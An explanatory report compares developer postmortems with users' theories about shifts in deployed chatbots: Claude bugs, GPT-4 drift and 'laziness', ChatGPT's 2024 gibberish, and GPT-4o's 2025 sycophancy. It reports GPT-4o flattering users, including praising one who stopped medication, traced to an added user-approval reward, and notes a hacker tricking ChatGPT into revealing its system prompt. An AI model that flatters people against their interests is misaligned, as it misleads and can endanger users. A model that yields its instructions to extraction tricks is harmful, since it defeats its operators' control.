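# Developer postmortems that overturned outside explanations of changes in AI model behavior

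## How a deployed model's behavior can change and what outsiders can see

An AI model's behavior can change after its release, and users tend to notice and guess at the reason before the developer has published anything. Some developers later issue a postmortem, a published account of what went wrong, why, and what the company will change, and it can differ a good deal from the users' guesses. In August and September 2025, programmers complained that Anthropic's model Claude had become worse at writing code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), some suspected Anthropic of throttling it on purpose, and others thought the company was running a cheaper, lower-precision copy. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, instead attributed the problems to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

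Part of the trouble is that "model" can mean either a file or the whole system that produces an answer. In April 2024, during an earlier round of complaints, Jason Clinton of Anthropic wrote that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and that the company saw nowhere for drift to occur, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison kept on his blog. Even if all of that was true, the file is only one part of the system, and the bugs of 2025 arose in other parts.

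### From the message to the server

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test is failing. Her message first goes to the harness, the product code around the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming, and the ChatGPT app is one for conversation. The harness puts her message into a much longer text that includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), the earlier conversation, parts of her files and descriptions of the tools the model can use. The model keeps no memory between requests, so anything from earlier that the harness leaves out cannot affect its reply.

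The system prompt is the quickest of these to change. In April 2025 OpenAI decided that a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about a day. A model can also perform worse without the right instructions. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing models, reports that a model named Chocolatine needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably with the rest.

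The harness also sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. More reasoning generally improves answers but takes longer. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness has to shorten it. Codex has the model summarize the conversation, then starts again from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with OpenAI's Codex team, 2025) reported that performance fell as these summaries accumulated within a session.

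The programmer's text, now thousands of words long, goes next to the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and route requests to it. Routing alone can change the answers she gets. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, had an automatic switch that chose which of several models would answer. The switch broke during the launch, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a post that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Users who complained that day were right that the answers were worse, but would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI had retrained the model. Even when the switch worked, a user asking "GPT-5" might get one of the best models available or one of the worst, and might move between them within a single conversation, as the business professor Ethan Mollick pointed out in a comment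 that Willison (2025) reposted.

Users often suspect quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 services that all ran gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Six of the services ran faster or 8-bit versions, and on a set of mathematics problems they scored on average 5.5 points below the 13 that kept 16-bit numbers. Tests of general knowledge showed no gap. Quantization can therefore produce roughly what programmers complain about, a model that chats as well as ever but gets the hard parts wrong. These results don't show that any given developer quantized its model. When OpenAI made its o3 model cheaper in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, said, "Not quantized. Weights are the same" (reposted in Willison, 2025).

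### How training sets the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that define it, and a large model has many billions of them. The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it can continue any document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good responses, written by people or older models, and adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, the developer's software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each such score is called a reward signal. OpenAI lists several kinds in its account of GPT-4o: whether a response is correct, whether it is helpful, whether it is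 safe, and whether users like it. Training combines these signals in a weighted sum.

Changing the weight given to each score in training can have unexpected effects. In an invented example, a blunt, accurate answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer with a mistake scores 0.7 and 1.0. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the blunt answer wins by 0.88 to 0.76. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.85 to 0.70, and training reinforces flattery even though nobody asked for it. OpenAI came to suspect a shift of this general kind in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

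Whether a model name always refers to the same weights depends on the product. For the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model, Sanders said that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name, with one openly labelled exception. In ChatGPT, a model can change and keep its name. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o there in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company updated that model for chat in August 2026 but did not change the version in Codex, so for a time two people could use "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day and be using different models. Some API names can also refer to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 through one such name twice, two months apart. Between the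 two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed.

### How a model picks its next word

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text.

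A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the most probable token rises to 87% and the least probable falls below 2%. With another common setting, top-p, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold, which Anthropic says is typically 0.99 or 0.999. A fault in this step can spoil an answer even when the model's weights haven't changed, and one of Anthropic's three bugs was such a fault.

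The same question can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers handle many people's requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the big number, it returns 0, but if it subtracts the big number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Occasionally, a tiny discrepancy of this kind changes which of two close tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs.

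So a busy server can give a different answer, though not necessarily a worse one, and the finding doesn't support the belief that developers serve a weaker model at peak hours. Because answers can vary this way, one bad answer after a good one is weak evidence that the model has changed. In earlier tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the researchers repeated a question.

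### The person reading the answer

The programmer's own judgment of the replies can also shift. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters choosing "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among individual voters whom the researchers could follow over time by a network identifier, so the rise was not just due to a change in who voted. In 2024, the stronger model of a pair kept winning as often as before. Voters still agreed on which answer was better, but they had become harder to satisfy with either.

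This is good evidence that people can perceive a decline when there is none. But a standard that rises gradually over months cannot explain a sudden spike in complaints, such as the one Anthropic saw on 29 August 2025.

Users' prompts also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the period of the test. The models trained on older prompts fell further behind as the gap in months grew. In coding, a project grows while its owner works on it, an objection some users raised during the Claude dispute. The Codex team saw its users attach more outside tools over time and advised them to keep their setups simple.

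### What shows from outside

Outsiders can always see the text of an answer and how fast it arrives. Beyond that, access varies by layer.

| Layer | What an outsider can observe | What only the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's name; answers to a fixed set of questions, asked again later | Training data, reward signals and their weighting |
| System prompt | The wording, if the developer publishes it or it leaks | The history of edits and the internal test results |
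| Harness | Visible settings, token counts, any open-source code | Internal experiments and the switches that turn features on for some users |
| Serving stack | Speed, errors, limits on length | Routing logs, and which chip handled which request |
| Sampling | Strange words in the output; token probabilities, where the API returns them | The sampling code and compiler settings |
| User | Her own prompts and saved sessions | Patterns across all users |

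When a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders have a fixed reference to compare services against. This allowed Gao and colleagues to distinguish the lower-precision services using only token probabilities. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured speed, length limits and error handling across companies that host such models, but declined to conclude from those figures that the answers were equally good. Closed models are harder to check. The compar:IA team could not verify whether a reply from a proprietary API came from the language model alone or had passed through routing, tools or other processing.

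Outsiders can still find clues in response data. In June 2026 a developer filed a report with OpenAI after auditing about 390,000 records of his own use of GPT-5.5. According to *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), wrong answers to complex tasks could come with a reasoning section of exactly 516 tokens. Such a precise number suggests a cause in the system but doesn't identify it.

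A visible system prompt can even mislead outsiders about the cause of a model's behavior. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that code OpenAI published for Codex in April 2026 included an instruction to GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they were relevant. The instruction was meant to suppress a habit the model already had. The habit came from a reward signal, which outsiders could not have found by reading the public code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found it by comparing outputs from training with the scores those outputs had earned.

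### One symptom, several causes

New weights or quantization could make a coding assistant that was reliable last month forget its plan and break working code. Claude Code users saw much the same symptoms in spring 2026 for other reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default for reasoning effort, a harness bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The previous summer, a misconfigured server had caused syntax errors in Claude's code. An assistant may also start making mistakes without any fault in the model or product, because the user's project has doubled in size.

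An outsider can narrow down the cause by running the same request in Claude Code and through the API, with the same model and settings. If it goes wrong only in Claude Code, the harness and its prompt become more likely causes and the weights a less likely one. The comparison takes many repetitions because sampling is random, and it doesn't work if the API request happens to reach a different group of servers. Developers can check more directly. After the Codex team improved its feedback tool, the team could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it.

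### Three claims in one complaint

A user who complains that "they quantized it to save money" is making three claims: that the answers really got worse, that quantization made them worse, and that the company did it knowingly. Each claim needs its own evidence. Outsiders can sometimes establish the first with careful testing. Establishing the second usually requires access to the system. The third is harder still, because it concerns what people at the company knew and wanted.

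A developer overturns an outside explanation when it shows that the change had a different mechanism or that nobody intended the result. It can do so while conceding that the change was real, as Anthropic did in September 2025. People also often treat proof that something broke as proof of motive. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, includes a post written when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The poster told readers to save screenshots for "when they quietly make it worse in a few weeks". A fault did affect Opus 4.1 later that month, but Anthropic attributed it to a misconfigured server.

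Intent also comes in degrees. Users say a model has been "nerfed", but the more exact term is deliberate degradation, which means that a developer knowingly reduces the quality users receive. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 many users believed Anthropic had nerfed Claude to control costs or free computing power for other models. Anthropic acknowledged that it had lowered the default reasoning effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. It later said that internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" for most tasks, so it knowingly accepted a small loss of quality for speed. That comes close to deliberate degradation, whatever the motive.

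Some customers think a company's motive doesn't matter. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post by a user angry at the company's silence, says, "Users don't experience intent; we experience results". That is a fair view of what a paying customer is owed. It is less useful for predicting what will happen next, because a company that made a mistake can fix it, while one that lowered quality to save money has a reason to do it again.

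A postmortem also differs from a denial or a notice that service is back to normal. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic posted a short status report, *Model output quality* (2025), which gave dates for two bugs and said the company never intentionally degrades its models, but did not explain how either bug worked. The postmortem eight days later explained the mechanisms and gave the share of requests affected, the reasons internal tests had missed the damage and the planned repairs. It included a snippet of code, which outside engineers could examine, that reproduced one of the numerical quirks involved. It also repeated, in stronger terms, that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand or server load, though readers have only the company's word for that.

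## Complaints and explanations in 2023 and 2024

By early summer 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 believed it had got worse since its release that March. Some thought OpenAI had degraded it to save computing time and money, a claim that spread along with an alleged leak of the model's design. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University recounted in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that OpenAI denied this and that these users took the denial as gaslighting. Skeptics included Willison (2023), who thought the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the model's flaws. Both sides relied mostly on personal impressions.

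### Prime numbers and code that would not run

In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered through its API. The researchers gave all four versions the same tasks, including checking whether numbers were prime and writing short programs.

The prime-number test had 500 questions, such as whether 17077 is prime, each with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only "No". GPT-3.5's problem in March was that it tended to write "No" first and then conclude, after reasoning, that the number was prime, and the researchers counted the "No"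 as its answer.

For the programming test, the researchers gave the models 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises, asked for only the code, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's March replies and 10% of its June replies. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 22% to 2%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described the prime-number result as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy", and it looked like proof to people who already suspected OpenAI.

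Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the paper showed a change in behavior but no evidence of lost abilities. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, the long first stage of its training, which is too expensive for developers to repeat on a released model. But they regularly fine-tune the model, and this affects which abilities it displays in response to a given prompt. So one should expect a model's behavior to vary a good deal while its abilities stay about the same.

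Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence was that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could score 100% by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without checking anything. They therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On an even mix of primes and composites, either habit would score about 50%. Even the long March answers mostly did no real checking. In one, GPT-4 listed the primes from 3 to 139 and stated that none of them divides 19997, without doing any division.

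They had left out composites with factors below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit, so their result doesn't show how the models would have done on easier composites.

The June GPT-4 scored lower on code because it put three backticks before and after its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly, and Python cannot run a file with those marks in it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the researchers had never evaluated whether the code was correct. LeetCode's judge did run tests, but it failed correct programs if they had stray marks around them. In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text and tested the programs again. The March GPT-4 stayed at 52% and the June GPT-4 rose from 10% to 70%, so the newer model had been writing better code in a format that the test rejected.

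The change could still do harm, since software that fed GPT-4's replies straight into another program would have broken. The revised paper also tests counting "happy" numbers, a task on which always giving the same answer would not have worked so well. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1 (19 becomes 82, then 68, then 100, then 1). When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June. When they didn't, the scores were 27.0% and 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped benefiting from the request for step-by-step reasoning, which many users relied on.

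Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that losing a behavior can hurt a user about as much as losing an ability. They also reported that Zaharia had confirmed the paper was not alleging intentional degradation. OpenAI responded to the wider criticism by keeping the March version available until at least the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. The change in behavior was real and came with a new version of the model, but people could still only guess what in the training had made the June version skip its reasoning.

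### The "lazy" GPT-4

In November 2023 users began to complain that ChatGPT was leaving work unfinished, for example by writing part of a program or table with instructions for them to fill in the rest. Mollick tried it and thought the complaints might be true, because the system could still do the tasks but left the work to him.

On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. One user asked how a model could start behaving differently if nobody had changed anything. In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, OpenAI explained that "the idea is not that the model has somehow changed itself". It wrote that a new version might do worse on only some prompts, and that customers and employees might take a long time to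 notice. Under this explanation, the fault could have been present since 11 November or earlier. OpenAI's first post referred only to "the model", which left open whether ChatGPT's system prompt had changed.

The company acknowledged that training a chat model was "not a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles and readiness to refuse requests.

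Many users preferred a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was trying to save money. Inc. Arabia's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* reported that some users suspected OpenAI had altered the model to use fewer tokens. Louise Matsakis wrote in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* that a lazier chatbot costs less to run. The Decoder raised the possibility that OpenAI had cut costs by distilling GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version, more heavily. Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. Saving money was a plausible motive, but nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had acted on it. A lazier model might not save money either, since a user who has to ask three times for the rest of a program also uses computing power.

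The other popular guess was that GPT-4 had learned to do less work in December. This was somewhat plausible because models learn from text by people, many of whom put off big projects until the new year, and chat products often place the current date in the system prompt. A model given the date might imitate this seasonal pattern.

Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. In a post that Willison (2023) copied to his blog, Lynch described giving the model the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. The mean reply length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% less. Using a t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, he found that a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries if the month made no difference.

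Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the gap with a sample of 240. In a post that Science Times (2023) reprinted, he also objected that the lengths did not follow the normal distribution that a t-test assumes. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he found no difference when he ran a test suited to such data. The failure to reproduce the result matters more than the objection, because a t-test on hundreds of samples is usually reliable enough even when the data are skewed, whereas an effect as clear as Lynch's should usually have appeared in Arawjo's smaller sample too. Zaharia told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that training text from December might well be less detailed, but that the difference was small and could be chance.

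Even if Lynch was right, replies that are 5% shorter are a long way from unfinished programs, and the complaints had started in November.

Almost three years later, *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger experiment on nine models that anyone can download, changing only the date in the system prompt to dates throughout 2024. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 14 percentage points on math problems and 7 on programming, but no part of the year was consistently better. On multiple-choice tests, the typical correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date that helped or hurt one model had the same effect on another only 51% of the time, about what chance would give.

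The study measured accuracy, not length, and did not include GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't directly settle Lynch's claim. But it does show a weakness in his design. If almost any change of date shifts a model's results a little, a gap between one date in May and one in December is weak evidence of a winter effect. He would have needed to test many dates in each season.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI responded to the complaints by releasing an updated preview of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). OpenAI did not give a cause in the announcement. Early in February, Altman declared that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*. By releasing a fix, OpenAI in effect conceded that the complaints had some basis. But further training can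 suppress a habit whatever its origin, so the fix doesn't show what caused the problem.

### The nonsense of 20 February 2024

About two weeks later, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish. One reply, which a user posted on Reddit and 404 Media reprinted, included the words "any medical today to the field of data". Another user got gibberish after asking how mattresses in East Asia differ from those in the West. This time the change was obvious. OpenAI announced an investigation on its status page and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue.

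The Independent reported that some users guessed OpenAI had set the temperature too high. This was a sensible guess, since the replies were full of improbable words. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* repeated the theory but could not verify it. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, was more careful, writing in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, "I won't speculate on the cause; we don't know."

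Within two days, OpenAI published a short postmortem on its status page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). An "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token. Software represents tokens as numbers, and the model had picked "slightly wrong numbers". In OpenAI's more technical description, "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". GPUs are the chips that run the model, and kernels are small programs that each do one piece of the arithmetic on those chips.

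OpenAI did not explain how slightly wrong numbers become nonsense, but it could happen in two ways. One is that the numbers identifying the tokens are themselves wrong. Neighboring token numbers need not stand for words with related meanings, so a number that is off by one can give an unrelated word.

The other involves the scores the model gives candidate tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The mattress is", and the model gives "soft" a score of 5 and "today" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, each extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, so the software should choose "soft" about 55 times as often as "today". If a faulty kernel takes two points from "soft" and adds two to "today", the words become equally likely. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and errors need to raise the scores of only some of them.

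The fault also does not have to occur often to affect most replies. If it produces one stray token in every 50, a 200-token reply has less than a 2% chance of containing none. Each stray token also affects those after it, so the model may continue a nonsensical sentence even when its later arithmetic is correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw a milder version of this spread. Changing the date altered the first words of a model's reasoning, and the difference could grow until the final answer changed. Those answers could still read normally because ordinary variation mostly swaps one plausible token for another, whereas ChatGPT was selecting implausible tokens in February 2024.

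Users who blamed the temperature setting had therefore identified the right stage of the process but the wrong fault. In the mattress example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would cut the advantage of "soft" from about 55:1 to about 7:1, and in a screenshot the output would look much like that of a broken kernel. OpenAI had made the optimization deliberately but had not intended the gibberish it caused. Its postmortem did not name the optimization, give the share of users affected or explain why testing had missed the problem.

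### Evidence of change without a cause

Some researchers tracked changes in model behavior without investigating the causes. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every day or every month and stored the answers. The team assumed that OpenAI might change the service because of its budget, engineering constraints or legal pressure, and said it would study how ChatGPT changed, not why.

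By putting fixed questions to dated versions of a model, outsiders could show that its behavior had changed, but seldom why. Later methods have made such tests more sensitive. Chen and colleagues could trace a sharp drop in scores to backticks in the model's output, but could not see what in OpenAI's training had led the model to add them. Willison thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story", since developers were building on a system that changed every few months without documentation.

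## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and what outsiders blamed

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI's release notes listed better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes" to how it responds, which were meant to make it more proactive. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

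That same Friday, a user on X complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Over the weekend, screenshots of the model's extravagant praise spread across social media. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, 2025). In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

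Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because, OpenAI later said, it wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation that night and a much fuller one on Friday 2 May.

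Altman conceded almost at once that the model flattered too much, so people argued mostly about what had caused the flattery and whether OpenAI had wanted it.

### What users saw

According to CNN (2025), when one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Another user made up a version of the trolley problem in which they sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT told them their choice was clear and not wrong, "just revealing". Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* cites a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which the model called "absolutely brilliant". By the user's account, it also advised investing $30,000.

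Many of these people were trying to provoke the model, and they posted the most absurd results. Such replies were not always easy to reproduce. In The Verge's *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman*, Del Valle described a user who told GPT-4o about stopping medication and hearing radio signals. GPT-4o praised the user for "speaking your truth". An editor at The Verge entered the same text and got a more measured answer. Random sampling or the two people's saved memories could explain the difference. The editor may also have been using the new system prompt, because the article came out after Altman's post on Sunday.

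Ordinary use gave less dramatic but more useful evidence. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) recounted asking for feedback on an outline and getting growing praise, until her material was "a game-changer". Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, noted that GPT-4o always answered 130 or 135 when asked to guess a user's IQ, which would put every user in roughly the top 2% of the population. Anyone could repeat that test, but Goedecke didn't report what earlier versions had answered.

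The flattery also began before the update. In *Personality and Persuasion* (2025), Mollick described a steady trend toward flattery and wrote that, even before the change, GPT-4o was far more flattering than o3, OpenAI's main reasoning model. eWeek traced the problem to an earlier update of 27 March, and Altman had blamed more than one update. Outsiders therefore had to explain both a gradual rise and a jump in late April, and an explanation that fit one might not fit the other.

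### A line in the system prompt

The first specific explanation came from Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI. On Monday 28 April he announced a first fix and wrote, "we originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison asked whether anyone had saved the system prompt from before and after the fix. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had saved both versions after tricking ChatGPT into revealing them.

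On 29 April, Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI replaced that passage with an instruction to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison concluded that the old wording had caused the problem. This was reasonable, since an OpenAI employee had blamed the prompt and the company had then removed a line that seemed to invite flattery.

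But Willison was comparing the prompt from the bad weekend with the one that replaced it. To show that the line had made the model suddenly worse, he also needed the prompt from before 24 April, because a line that was already there could not by itself explain the change. In a later correction, Willison noted that other observers had reported that the line had been there for much longer. He added that OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the old model was back.

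The prompt theory was at least the easiest to test. If the prompt caused the flattery, the flattery should have stopped when OpenAI changed the prompt, and it should never have appeared when the same model ran without that prompt. In practice, neither test gave a clear result. OpenAI began restoring the old model within hours of changing the prompt, so a user who found ChatGPT less flattering on Tuesday couldn't tell which change was responsible.

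Outsiders needed the API to run the model without ChatGPT's prompt, but reports differed on whether the new version was available there. Neowin reported on 25 April that developers could not yet access it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to ChatGPT's newest model. Even if Neowin was right, outsiders could have tested the prompt's effect by giving the leaked prompt to an older GPT-4o and checking whether it began to flatter users.

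Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that wording could solve the problem. He told Goldman that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". He thought the difficulty lay in training, because developers don't know how to give a model exactly the values they want.

### Training on user approval

Goedecke blamed training too, in a post the day before OpenAI's first explanation. In his account, developers reward a model for replies that users rate with a thumbs-up, and users give that rating to flattering replies as well as accurate ones. He thought competition made this worse, because AI companies also tune their models for rankings based on users' votes, like Chatbot Arena's.

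Mollick gave an example of how those rankings can reward flattery. Meta had entered a private version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). When a tester asked for a riddle whose answer was 3.145, Meta's model complimented the tester on "a very nice challenge" and produced a long, nonsensical riddle full of emoji. The tester preferred it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's riddle, which was dull but correct.

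Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, had a more precise guess, which Nolan quoted on 29 April. Piper said OpenAI had been A/B testing new personalities, giving randomly chosen users different versions. She thought flattering answers probably won when people compared them side by side, but users hated the flattery once it was everywhere. She called this a "New Coke phenomenon", after the sweeter recipe that replaced the original Coca-Cola in 1985. The new recipe had done well in taste tests, but Coca-Cola had to bring the original back.

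Her argument depends on the difference between judging one answer and judging many. A writer can use a model's praise to decide which drafts to keep if the model praises only the better half. If it praises every draft, the writer learns nothing from the praise but may still enjoy each compliment. A company that asks the writer to rate one reply at a time will therefore collect good ratings and fail to notice that the praise is no longer informative.

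If training caused the flattery, it was in the model's weights. A new system prompt might then reduce it but would probably not remove it, while restoring the old weights should reverse whatever the update had added. This fits what happened, since OpenAI continued the rollback after changing the prompt. Unlike the prompt theory, Piper's explanation also implied that the new model would have done better in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI confirmed on 2 May that it had.

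Goedecke's argument did not explain the timing. If developers had always trained chatbots on approval, that would explain why chatbots flatter, and perhaps why they had gradually come to flatter more, but not why GPT-4o became so much worse in one week. Something in the training had to be new, and OpenAI's fuller account identified it as an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a note he then added to his post, Goedecke wrote that the most interesting part was that the company had not used those ratings in reinforcement learning before.

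### Flattery as a business plan

Others thought OpenAI had wanted a flattering model because people would spend more time with it. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, argued on 29 April that OpenAI already had plenty of users and now needed to keep them. He believed it was after the market for AI companions. Character.AI, a site in that market where people chat with invented personas, had once held young users' attention far longer than ChatGPT did. Romero thought OpenAI had intended the flattery and that its only failure was not disguising it well enough.

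Romero described a plausible motive for the flattery but had little evidence that OpenAI had acted on it. He relied partly on a remark by Mikhail Parakhin that sycophancy training "is needed". Romero inferred from it that OpenAI had told the people who rate its model's answers to reward flattery, but Parakhin had run Bing at Microsoft, so his remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI told its raters. Romero also conceded that he saw no sign of intent in the leaked system prompt, and he concluded that the flattery was "partly intentional and partly not".

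Some evidence counted against this theory. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the assistant not to flatter users or always agree with them. The company also withdrew the update within days. Neither fact rules out the theory, since a company can publish a rule against flattery and still reward staff for usage figures that flattery improves.

A theory about motive is compatible with almost any mechanism, because a company chasing engagement could use the prompt or the training. Unlike the other explanations, Romero's theory predicted that OpenAI would bring the flattery back in a subtler form after the uproar, which nobody could check in April. His theory was also hard to test because he described the withdrawal as "part of the plan", so pulling the update did not weaken the theory, even though keeping the update would have confirmed it.

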